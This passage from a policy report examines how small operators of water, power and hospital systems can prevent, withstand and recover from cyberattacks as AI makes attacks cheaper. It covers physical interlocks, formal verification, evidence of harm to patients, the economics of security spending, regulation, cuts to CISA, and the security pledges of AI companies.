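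AI may make testing more important if vendors begin to ship patches that AI has written. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two frontier models write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known way of exploiting a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, and the researchers chose hard ones, but the operator of a pump, for example, fears unplanned changes in how its software behaves.

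Owners can follow both kinds of advice by applying them to different machines. The town can patch its office computers, firewall and gateway daily, because a faulty patch there interrupts work but not the water supply. Outsiders can also reach these machines. The PLC can wait for a tested patch, provided the other measures keep attackers away from it. The NCSC likewise advises owners to invest in boundary equipment that they can update without disturbing the plant.

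### Limits that software cannot override

All the measures so far are meant to keep an attacker from sending the PLC a harmful command. Engineers can also build the plant so that such a command does little harm. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the pipe is high enough to push it open. A mechanical interlock is a physical part, such as a sliding bar, that keeps two switches from being on at once. A hard-wired trip is an electrical circuit that cuts the power when a sensor reading crosses a limit. None of these devices runs software, so an attacker can't reprogram them.

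The town could hang a float switch near the top of its tank and wire it directly into the pump's power supply. If an attacker raises the set point to ten metres, the water lifts the float, which opens the circuit and stops the pump, whatever the PLC commands. The town could also choose a chemical dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount even at full speed.

Safety systems that run software offer less certain protection. Many plants use a safety controller, a special PLC that shuts the process down in an emergency. The attackers described in the August warning were also targeting some of these controllers.

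Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method for deciding where such limits belong, called cyber-informed engineering. Its central idea is that the engineers who design a plant should plan for sabotage as they already plan for broken parts, and not leave it to the security staff. Its twelve principles include simplifying designs, layering defences and knowing which parts of a plant are digital (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (2023) sets out questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life.

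Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, turn the method into four steps, which the town could follow in an afternoon with its contractor:

1. Define what the system is for and which functions it can't do without. For the town, this means keeping enough safe water in the tank.
2. List the data and the sequence of operations. For the town, this is the control loop that runs from the tank's sensor through the PLC to the pump.
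3. Go through the sequence and ask what an attacker could do at each point. The attacker might block a reading, falsify it, send a false command or alter the calculation. If the PLC receives a false low reading, for example, the pump runs until the tank overflows.
4. Choose a remedy, which may be a security measure or a change to the equipment. Here the float switch is cheap, and it works against all four kinds of manipulation.

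Their example is a microgrid, a small local power network that can disconnect from the main grid and supply a neighbourhood by itself. In their design, a dedicated relay and controller disconnect it, separately from the PLC that runs the other equipment, so an attacker who takes over the PLC can't use it to prevent the switch to backup power.

Physical limits also have gaps. The float switch prevents an overflow, but an attacker can still turn the pump off and let the tank run dry. Most trips shut something down, which is the right response in a chemical plant but can cause harm in a waterworks. The town could add a second float near the bottom that starts the pump directly, though this means more wiring and another part to test. Floats stick and relief valves seize if nobody checks them. Idaho National Laboratory presents the method as a complement to ordinary security standards, which seems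 right because it limits the worst damage, while the other measures make any damage less likely.

The town needs no AI for any of these measures, from unplugging the modem to installing the float switch.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patching removes flaws one at a time, after somebody has found them. Software makers can also write programs in ways that rule out whole classes of flaws from the start.

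The most important class of vulnerability involves memory. Programmers still write much of the software inside industrial equipment in older languages such as C and C++. A program in these languages may set aside space for a message of 100 characters and then accept one of 200. The extra characters overwrite the adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can make the machine run the attacker's instructions. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of the serious vulnerabilities in some of their main products to memory errors.

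Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors automatically. Some check every access while the program runs. Rust, a newer language suited to small devices, does much of the checking before the program runs and will not build one that breaks its memory rules. But rewriting old software is slow and can introduce new mistakes, and programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks where they need direct control of the hardware. A memory-safe PLC with a factory password is also open to anyone who knows that password.

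Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every case the proof covers, whereas a test can only show that the program worked on the inputs somebody tried. A programmer writes the specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

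Verifying software with proofs has always been difficult because it takes so much labour. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer) with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), its verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few companies could justify that much work for ordinary software.

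AI is unusually well suited to this work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A person doesn't have to trust the model or read the proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, showed that this works on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

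The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the test program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs cover the compiled code that the machine runs, so they would also catch an error introduced by the compiler.

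This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the parts of a library that the tests use. It shows that the library doesn't fail in certain ways, not that it gives correct answers. It also assumes a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design much less common than the x86 chips in most office computers and servers. The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the new project's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that it doesn't crash. Even so, proofs for 123 libraries would have been impractical at the old price.

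Others are already working on the chip problem. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof of a complete run of a Linux program on x86, which the team produced using frontier models guided by human experts. The proof shows that such work is possible on x86, but because it covers only one program, it is little evidence of how much effort producing many such proofs would take.

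When proofs are easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a proof covers only what is in its specification and its model of the machine. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the point is sound. If the specification for a pump controller omits the rule that the pump must stop when the tank is full, even a flawless proof won't show that the pump will stop.

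Proofs also protect nobody until the proven code is in use. The newsletter astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only where there is a concrete plan for adopting the verified version. The town can do little to speed this up. The PLC's manufacturer must first build verified code into a product, and then the town must replace or update a controller that may have years of service left.

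## Resilience: keeping services running when an attack succeeds

An attacker may get into a waterworks even if its owner has taken every precaution. Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service running, or to restore it quickly, after an attack succeeds.

A system can have either hardening or resilience without the other. Suppose the small town has hardened its waterworks by putting the PLC behind a gateway and a well-configured firewall, but nobody has saved a copy of the PLC's program, and the only operator who could run the pump by hand has retired. Few attackers will get in, but one who does could leave the taps dry until the contractor has rebuilt the program. Now suppose the town has instead left the PLC on the internet with its factory password, but has a full water tower, a saved program and operators who practise running the pump by hand. Attackers could stop the pump every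 month without any household losing its supply.

### How long people can wait

The most useful measure of resilience is time. When a service fails, its operator has to restore it or find a substitute before people come to harm. A town with two days of water in its tower has two days to do this. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* that a delay of minutes to hours can be decisive for patients with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury.

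A partial substitute can make a reserve last longer. If the town's operators can pump three-quarters of normal demand by hand, the water tower only has to supply the rest, so a two-day supply lasts eight days.

Losing certain systems for public safety, health care, water and emergency management could contribute to large-scale deaths and injuries within 48 hours, according to *Fragile Foundations* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, published it after a 100-day project with volunteers from engineering, security, AI and policy.

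The project started from CISA's list of 55 "national critical functions" and kept those that directly maintain health and safety. The initial selection, listed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), was electricity, water and sewage, medical care and records, public safety, emergency management, food, rail, pipelines, and fixed-line and internet connections. A working group then had to establish which losses would do most harm, how each would spread to other services, and which operators had the fewest resources. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the 48 hours should be read as a warning about the worst cases, since a power cut, for example, causes deaths sooner in a heatwave than in a mild spring.

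The institute's advice is for "cyber-poor" operators, its term for those that lack incentives, information or resources. It considers them unlikely to deploy AI-powered defences, so it tells them to disconnect what they cannot protect and to practise a "Day Without Internet". It also planned to give them short lists of questions for their vendors and insurers, and suggested a trade-in scheme for equipment that no one can patch any more. In *Fragile Foundations*, an account of the project's first meeting, Ellis (2026) summarises the project's view that most of the fixes for threats from hackers come, for now, from engineering.

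### Running by hand and running alone

Many pumps and circuit breakers have a switch on the equipment that takes it off automatic control. With a pump on manual, an operator can read the gauge on the tank and start and stop the pump as needed. Manual operation requires people at every site, day and night, and a utility that automated to save on wages may not have them. Some processes, such as matching supply and demand on a power grid from second to second, are also too fast for anyone to run by hand.

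A plant can also keep its automatic controls if it can run without outside connections. In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators to prepare for this. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* says they should plan for a scenario in which they can't trust their telecoms, internet, vendors or suppliers, and attackers already have a foothold in the OT network. Operators should be able to cut that network off from business and outside networks and keep supplying their most critical customers, for weeks or even months according to SecurityWeek.

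The American Hospital Association (2026) notes that isolation could let essential services continue where operators might otherwise shut down completely. Colonial Pipeline might have kept pumping in 2021 if it had been sure it could separate its pipeline controls from the infected office network.

Part of a power grid can run alone too, which engineers call islanding. Operators open the breakers that connect an area to the rest of the grid, and generators inside the area must then meet its demand. If they cannot meet all of it, operators disconnect some customers so that hospitals and waterworks keep their supply. At least one generator has to set the frequency that the others follow, so an area without a suitable generator cannot form an island. Before reconnecting, operators must synchronize the island with the main grid, because closing the breaker at the wrong moment can damage generators.

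Isolation often fails because of a forgotten connection. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out that recovery procedures may depend on a licensing server or the business network. An engineer with a working spare computer and a saved program could then be unable to open the software that loads it. Isolation also does not remove malicious code that is already inside, so operators need a way to rebuild their systems.

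### Rebuilding

Rebuilding starts with backups. Ransomware groups look for backups and encrypt them too, so at least one copy has to be offline, such as on a disk in a locked cupboard. The town should save the PLC's program and settings, and the software needed to install them. It should also keep older copies, because intruders such as Volt Typhoon have stayed in some networks for years, and last month's backup may contain their changes.

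Some equipment may need replacing. A waterworks can keep a spare PLC with the program already loaded at little cost. Large power transformers are much harder to replace because manufacturers build them to order and delivery can take years, so utilities share spares. After a simulated supply-chain attack, two US organisations proposed a national reserve of technology components with long delivery times, CyberScoop reported. Most cyberattacks leave heavy equipment intact, but a shortage of small parts can delay recovery if many operators need the same controller at once.

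Staff also have to rehearse recovery, because a drill shows whether the backup loads, who has the password and which system has to come back first. The town could switch its pump to manual for a day each year while the contractor restores the saved program to the spare PLC. Utilities also rely on mutual aid, in which neighbouring utilities lend crews and equipment, as American power companies do after hurricanes.

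### What happens to patients

The best evidence of how disruption harms people comes from hospitals, because they record deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) uses data from 2016 to 2021 to link ransomware attacks on US hospitals to billing records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In a working-paper version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals. The hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients in the first week of an attack and returned to normal within about three weeks.

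The researchers compared the death rate of patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with that of patients whose stays had ended in the preceding weeks. They excluded patients who arrived after the attack began because attacked hospitals divert ambulances and so receive different patients. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, even without an attack. To remove this effect, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted the result. The remaining difference is the effect of the attack, provided that death rates at the two groups of hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

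About 3.7 percent of the patients in the sample died in hospital. In the appendix to the published paper, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. This is a 34 to 38 percent increase, or roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when the attack started. Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate of 69 to 76 extra deaths in total over six years.

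This total excludes younger people and the many older Americans in private Medicare plans. The effect is also less certain than the published figures suggest. With one comparison group, the working paper found an increase of only 0.77 points, which was marginally significant, and it found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have been discharged and died soon afterwards at home or in a hospice. Alternatively, the 30-day figures may be too noisy to reveal an effect of this size.

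But the working paper also found a larger increase, of 36 to 55 percent, in the 31 attacks known to have diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care. We would expect this if the disruption itself was killing people. The study is good evidence that ransomware kills some hospital patients, but weaker evidence of how many.

Short attacks may do much less harm. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that total admissions at infected English hospitals fell by about 6 percent during the 2017 attack. It found no difference in mortality, but the attack lasted less than a day.

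### When a supplier fails

A hospital can also lose essential services when a supplier is attacked. On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled almost all the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. By late September, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). More than 90% of these were postponed in the first eight weeks. At that point, Synnovis had rebuilt or was still rebuilding more than 60 core laboratory systems (NHS England, 2024).

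The attack also kept some hospitals from quickly matching blood to patients, so they had to use more of the universal O types. BTW Media reports that their use of O-negative blood rose by 94 percent, which, along with seasonal pressures, contributed to a national shortage.

A year later, managers had confirmed nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, 170 of which had harmed patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025) breaks these down into 155 cases of low harm, 14 of moderate harm and one of severe harm. King's College Hospital's trust also confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The trust listed a long wait for a blood test result among several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. These figures include only cases that staff noticed and reported, so they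 probably leave out some harm, such as a cancer found later because of the attack.

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 reached far more hospitals. Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, processes medical claims and prescriptions for much of the United States. Criminals used stolen credentials to log in through a remote-access portal that had no multi-factor authentication. When the company disconnected its systems, many pharmacies could no longer check patients' insurance and many hospitals could not get paid. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach had exposed the data of about 190 million people.

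Of the nearly 1,000 hospitals their trade association surveyed that March, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association was seeking government relief at the time. "Direct effects" could mean anything from a day's delay to a missed operation, so the survey shows how widely one supplier's failure spread but not how many patients it harmed.

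The review by Straw and colleagues catalogued 316 harms, drawn from 59 published studies and posts on Reddit. Doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, and staff working on paper missed allergies that software would have flagged. The harms were not a random sample, and many came from posts that nobody could verify, so the total doesn't measure how often such harms happen. The review does suggest that manual operation is riskier in a hospital than at a waterworks, because the computers a hospital loses also catch mistakes.

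### When the neighbours are under attack too

Neighbouring hospitals are an important reason the death toll has not been higher. McGlave and colleagues found that these hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom attacked hospitals could not treat, and that the death rate among their own patients did not rise.

An attack on one hospital can also strain others nearby, which take on extra work. In May 2021, ransomware hit four San Diego hospitals that together handled about a quarter of the region's acute inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby emergency departments that were not infected. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent, confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, and patients who left without seeing a doctor rose from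 158 to 360. Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan. But Straw and colleagues cite another study of hospitals near an attacked one, in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. Such cases are rare, so a few deaths can change the percentage a great deal.

The load on neighbouring hospitals grows faster than the number of hospitals attacked. If attackers disable a quarter of a region's hospital capacity and all those patients move, the remaining hospitals must each take a third more patients than normal. If attackers disable half, the remaining hospitals must take twice their normal number, and at three-quarters, four times. Real attacks displace only some patients, but the load rises in the same way. Rural areas have less margin. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that attacked rural hospitals were four to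 seven times farther from the nearest unaffected hospital than attacked urban hospitals were.

Mutual aid between utilities has the same weakness. After a hurricane, crews can come from regions it didn't hit, but an attack on a widely used controller can hit towns in every region at once, as the Minnesota attacks did on a small scale. A utility that expects to be next will keep its crews at home, and the victims may all need the same few contractors and the same spare parts.

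AI makes simultaneous attacks easier, because one attacker can run many agents at once. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that terrorists and individuals, not only states, may become able to attack on a large scale. That is still a forecast, but an attacker who only wants to overwhelm repair crews can lock operators out without understanding each plant.

Operators should therefore assume that no help will come for the first few days. Water in a tower, an offline backup and an operator who can run the pump are useful even if many other towns are under attack. Hospitals have fewer such options because they cannot do blood tests in advance in case they lose their laboratory.

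### Whether planning for failure excuses weak prevention

US policy has moved toward resilience. The president's council of science advisers published a report on the resilience of systems that connect computers to physical equipment (PCAST, 2024).

In June 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called major disruptions to critical infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). Geller writes that the government has shifted its strategy away from prevention and towards resilience.

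Critics can reasonably object that planning for successful attacks lets owners off too easily. An executive who hears that break-ins are inevitable may decide not to pay for multi-factor authentication, leaving patients and residents to bear the consequences. The hospital evidence partly supports this objection. Most attacked hospitals were back to normal within three weeks, but some of their patients had probably died by then. Backups also cannot undo the theft of medical records.

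However, the evidence supports both preventing successful attacks and limiting the harm they do. The expected harm from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it does if it succeeds. Halving either factor halves the expected harm, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. McGlave and colleagues likewise recommend minimum security standards for hospitals, to make successful attacks rarer, and requirements to plan for incidents, to make them less severe.

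Resilience and prevention also compete for money less than the objection assumes. To prepare a plant to run without outside connections, its owner usually has to find and list them all, and can then close the ones nobody needs. The objection is strongest where resilience exists only on paper. A written recovery plan costs little and may satisfy an inspector, but the owner can learn whether it works only by testing it, which means switching pumps to manual control and restoring systems from backup.

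## Why operators underinvest and who could pay

Suppose an attack leaves a town of 5,000 households without water for three days. If each household pays $50 a month, the waterworks loses about $25,000 in revenue and has to pay for repairs. Its customers lose far more, because restaurants and schools close and the hospital has to send dialysis patients elsewhere. Economists call the customers' losses an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one making the decision. A utility that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security, even if it calculates them correctly.

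When Colonial Pipeline shut down, drivers across the Southeast bore much of the cost. Good security also helps other operators, who don't pay for it. For example, a utility that expels an intruder stops the intruder from using its network to attack its neighbours.

Many American water systems belong to the towns they serve, so in principle the residents who pay for security are the same people who would suffer an outage. But residents see their water bill every month and can't tell when security has prevented an attack, so a council that raises rates to pay for security gets little credit.

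### What it pays an operator to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on security if it cares only about its own losses. Let v be the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, and L the loss from a breach. If the firm spends z, the probability falls to S(z,v), the residual risk. The firm chooses z to maximise

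(v − S)L − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should stop when another dollar of security would save it less than a dollar.

One of their formulas for the residual risk is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effectively each dollar reduces risk. With a = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the risk, but the second $100,000 only reduces it to a third of its original level. With this formula, the best amount to spend is z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a.

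Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility has a 10 percent chance of a breach over some period. A breach would cost $50 million in total, of which the utility would bear $2 million.

| Chance of breach without spending | Loss counted | Best spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million (utility only) | about $41,000 | 7.1% |
| 10% | $50 million (everyone) | about $607,000 | 1.4% |
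| 30% | $2 million (utility only) | about $145,000 | 12.2% |
| 30% | $50 million (everyone) | about $1.12 million | 2.4% |

In the first case, the utility could prevent about $2.8 million in expected harm by raising its spending from $41,000 to $607,000. It doesn't, because the extra $566,000 would save it only $113,000. If a breach would cost the utility $1 million or less, its best choice is to spend nothing.

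The 30 percent rows show a case where AI has made attacks cheaper and more of them succeed. The utility responds sensibly by more than tripling its spending, but its residual risk still rises from 7.1 to 12.2 percent. Keeping the risk at 7.1 percent would take about $324,000, more than twice what it is in the utility's own interest to spend. Owners can therefore spend more in response to AI and still leave the public less safe than before.

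The size of these effects depends on the formula and the numbers. With this formula, the utility's preferred residual risk is five times the socially best one for any a and v, as long as the utility spends something, because the public loss is 25 times the private loss and the square root of 25 is five. Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, a decision-maker who cares only about averages, and spending that can be any amount, with no fixed costs. They say the model is not intended for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses. People generally pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, so the illustration probably understates what society should spend.

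*Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) describes an extension that adds other people's losses to the firm's own, as the $50 million rows do. It also explains the model's best-known result, that a firm should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss. This result holds for many formulas but not all. The limit applies to whichever loss the firm counts, so an executive who counts only the company's losses will get an answer that is too low for the public.

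The calculation also leaves out operators' ignorance of their own risks. Even a selfish owner would unplug the small town's exposed modem, but its operators don't know it is exposed. Underinvestment is therefore partly due to a lack of skilled people, and better incentives help only if someone at the utility can act on them.

### Requiring security by law

A mandate requires owners to meet a minimum level of security whether or not it is in their own interest. It makes the most sense where an attack would harm the public much more than the owner, but someone has to inspect the plants, and the owner still has to find the money to comply.

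In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the policy that October after legal challenges from states and industry groups, which Sabin cites as an example of how slowly such efforts move. The challengers argued that the agency had read an old law too broadly and that small systems couldn't afford the work. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, but not to fix what they find, and most American water systems are too small for the law to cover.

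The power grid has had binding standards for well over a decade, covering matters such as access control, staff training and recovery plans. In 2019 the body that enforces them fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. Lee thinks the largest electricity companies could expel Volt Typhoon, but that water utilities probably never would. The standards may explain this difference, but large electricity companies also have more money, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the standards help. The standards apply to the high-voltage grid and large generators, but not to most local distribution.

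The European Union's NIS2 directive is much broader, covering 18 sectors, though it exempts most organisations with fewer than 50 employees. It makes managers responsible for security and allows fines on the most important organisations of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but by May 2025 the European Commission had formally warned 19 of the 27 for not finishing. It is too early to tell whether NIS2 has prevented many attacks.

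As introduced in November 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill addresses supplier failures by letting regulators designate critical suppliers. These could include laboratory companies such as Synnovis, whose failure stopped operations at several hospitals. The bill also extends the existing rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

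All these rules are weakest for small operators. This is partly deliberate, because fining a town that employs two plant operators would not help it hire a third.

### Grants, insurance and vendor liability

A grant has to be large to close the gap. In the first example above, the utility bears $2 million of the $50 million harm, or 4 percent. It would choose the socially best level of spending only if it also paid 4 percent of the cost and a grant covered the other 96 percent.

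The 2021 infrastructure law created the main American programme for state and local governments, providing $1 billion over four years. The federal share of a project started at 90 percent and fell to 60 percent in the last year. In the illustration, a 90 percent grant would reduce the residual risk to 2.2 percent, while a 60 percent grant would reduce it only to 4.5 percent. Divided equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, the money comes to only about $2,800 a year each, which might pay for a firewall but not for anyone to manage it. Sabin quotes a security researcher who warns that uncertainty about further federal grants leaves communities more exposed.

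Insurance can improve security when insurers check their customers' defenses. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised premiums and many began to require multi-factor authentication. Without such checks, insurance can weaken security. If a policy covers $1.5 million of the utility's $2 million loss and the premium doesn't depend on the utility's security, the utility has only $500,000 at stake, and its optimal extra spending on security falls from $41,000 to zero.

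Even a careful insurer mostly wants to prevent the losses it covers, which don't include disruption to residents' lives. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. That would exclude much of what Volt Typhoon seems to be preparing.

Vendors are often best placed to prevent harm, because a manufacturer that ships controllers without a shared default password protects every buyer at once. But they usually disclaim responsibility for damage in their software licences. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress didn't pass such a law.

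The European Union has gone further with two laws. A revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defect can claim compensation. From December 2027, a separate regulation will require makers of most digital products to ship them with secure default settings and supply security updates. Vendors will pass some of the cost on to buyers, which is reasonable if those buyers avoid larger losses. Neither law does much to secure a controller installed ten years ago. It would also be hard to blame the manufacturer alone if a contractor connected that controller to the internet.

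### Shared services and the cuts to CISA

Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out the fact that a small operator can't hire a fraction of a security analyst on its own. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, a utility whose optimal spending is $41,000 won't hire one, but ten utilities could share one for $15,000 each. Sharing also makes each dollar more effective, since the analyst learns from all ten plants. If sharing doubled *a*, the model's measure of how effective spending is, the utility in the first example would spend about $50,000 and its residual risk would fall to 5 percent.

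In September 2025, the federal government was offering state, local and tribal governments free vulnerability scanning, phishing tests and regional advisers (CISA, 2025). A separate programme offers shared services to operators in energy, water, health care, communications and transport. Its funding is annual, and CISA (2025) warns that future services depend on Congress, so a utility can't count on having them next year.

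The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings to public bodies and helps them respond to attacks, has lost its federal funding and now charges for membership, according to *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond* (Lohrmann, 2025). Public bodies with the smallest budgets are the most likely to drop out.

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, since the start of 2025. About 40 percent of positions in key areas were vacant, according to an internal memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. The administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from the agency's budget, and Congress settled on a cut of about $300 million, according to *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). For 2027, the White House has proposed a budget of about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025.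 Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) puts the proposed cut at up to $707 million and 766 posts, probably because it uses a different baseline. Congress hasn't yet decided on the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

On 25 August 2026, six days after the warning about AI-generated scripts, a senior CISA official told field staff to stop performing six kinds of free assessment. In these assessments, regional advisers met operators, asked them about topics such as ransomware and suppliers, and used a software tool to produce a report with recommendations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA called the assessments redundant and now directs operators to a general questionnaire.

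Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's cybersecurity division, disagreed. He said the two complement each other, because the questionnaire helps an operator decide where to focus and the assessments measure how well it is doing. Operators can still run old versions of the software themselves, but a town that doesn't know about its modem needs the adviser more than the software. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, saw no obvious replacement that such operators could afford. McKay quotes James Lewis, a policy researcher, on waterworks with about 12 employees where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time".

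It is harder to say how much the cuts have weakened defences. Axios notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. The Democratic lawmakers who asked Congress's auditors to investigate said that little was known about the effects (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA plans to hire about 300 people, which would replace roughly a third of those who left.

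In October CISA published its CISA 2030 strategy. *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that it puts rapid detection, response and resilience ahead of "passive defense". The agency will spend a year reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The strategy also promises guidance on supplier risks but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). The brief treatment of AI is a smaller problem than staffing, since the most urgent repairs don't need AI. Detection and response take people, and the White House is proposing to cut the agency that would have to supply them.

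### What the company pledges are worth

AI companies have begun to offer help. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme for operators of essential services and other defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the programme as subsidised access to the company's security models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants participants to use the full amount within six months, by about early March 2027.

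The headline figure for OpenAI's subsidy equals what Congress provided for state and local cybersecurity over four years, but the subsidy has narrower uses. A town can spend a federal grant on an electrician or a new gateway. It can use OpenAI's subsidy to have a model review its firewall settings or help test a fix, but someone else would have to pay for equipment such as a float switch.

OpenAI has not divided the $1 billion into cash, staff time and model access, or explained how it values the access. If it uses list prices, the cost to OpenAI is probably lower, because list prices normally include a margin over the cost of computing. A utility that would otherwise have paid full price would still benefit, but the $1 billion should not be added to public spending as if it were the same kind of money. "Subsidised" may also mean that some users still pay part of the bill.

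OpenAI is starting a pilot with MS-ISAC that gives a first group of public bodies and water systems model access, guided training and hands-on help. The training may prove more useful than the access. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* cautions that many operators also need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. The pilot partly fills the gap left by the end of federal funding, though only for a small group so far. OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities hit by the water attacks up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. It says teams used this support to check their systems and develop patches while the water kept running.

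In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), so cash makes up about 4 percent of the total. It donated $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits went mainly to large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, not to waterworks.

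The donations are a sensible response to externalities, because one repair to a common program protects everyone who installs it. They also address an especially clear case of underinvestment, since volunteers maintain much open-source software and its users pay nothing. But a small utility benefits only when the repair is installed on its own equipment, which may never happen for an old controller.

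Anthropic also set a price for use once the credits run out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A job in which the model reads ten million tokens of code, settings and logs and writes one million would cost $375. Running it weekly would cost $19,500 a year, nearly half of the $41,000 that the utility in the example would choose to spend on all its security. Newer models may do the same work for less, but the utility would still need someone to read the results.

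Security companies have been giving away help for longer. Dragos' *Community Defense Program* offers its monitoring software and training free to American and Canadian utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. CyberScoop's *Accenture shells out $4.18B on three companies in big industrial cybersecurity push* reports that Accenture, a consulting firm, agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake in Dragos for $3.25 billion. The two companies also back a foundation with SANS, an institute that trains security staff. A foundation with an endowment can keep paying for years, but one that relies on annual gifts depends on its founders' budgets. Accenture will also expect a return on its $3.25 billion investment.

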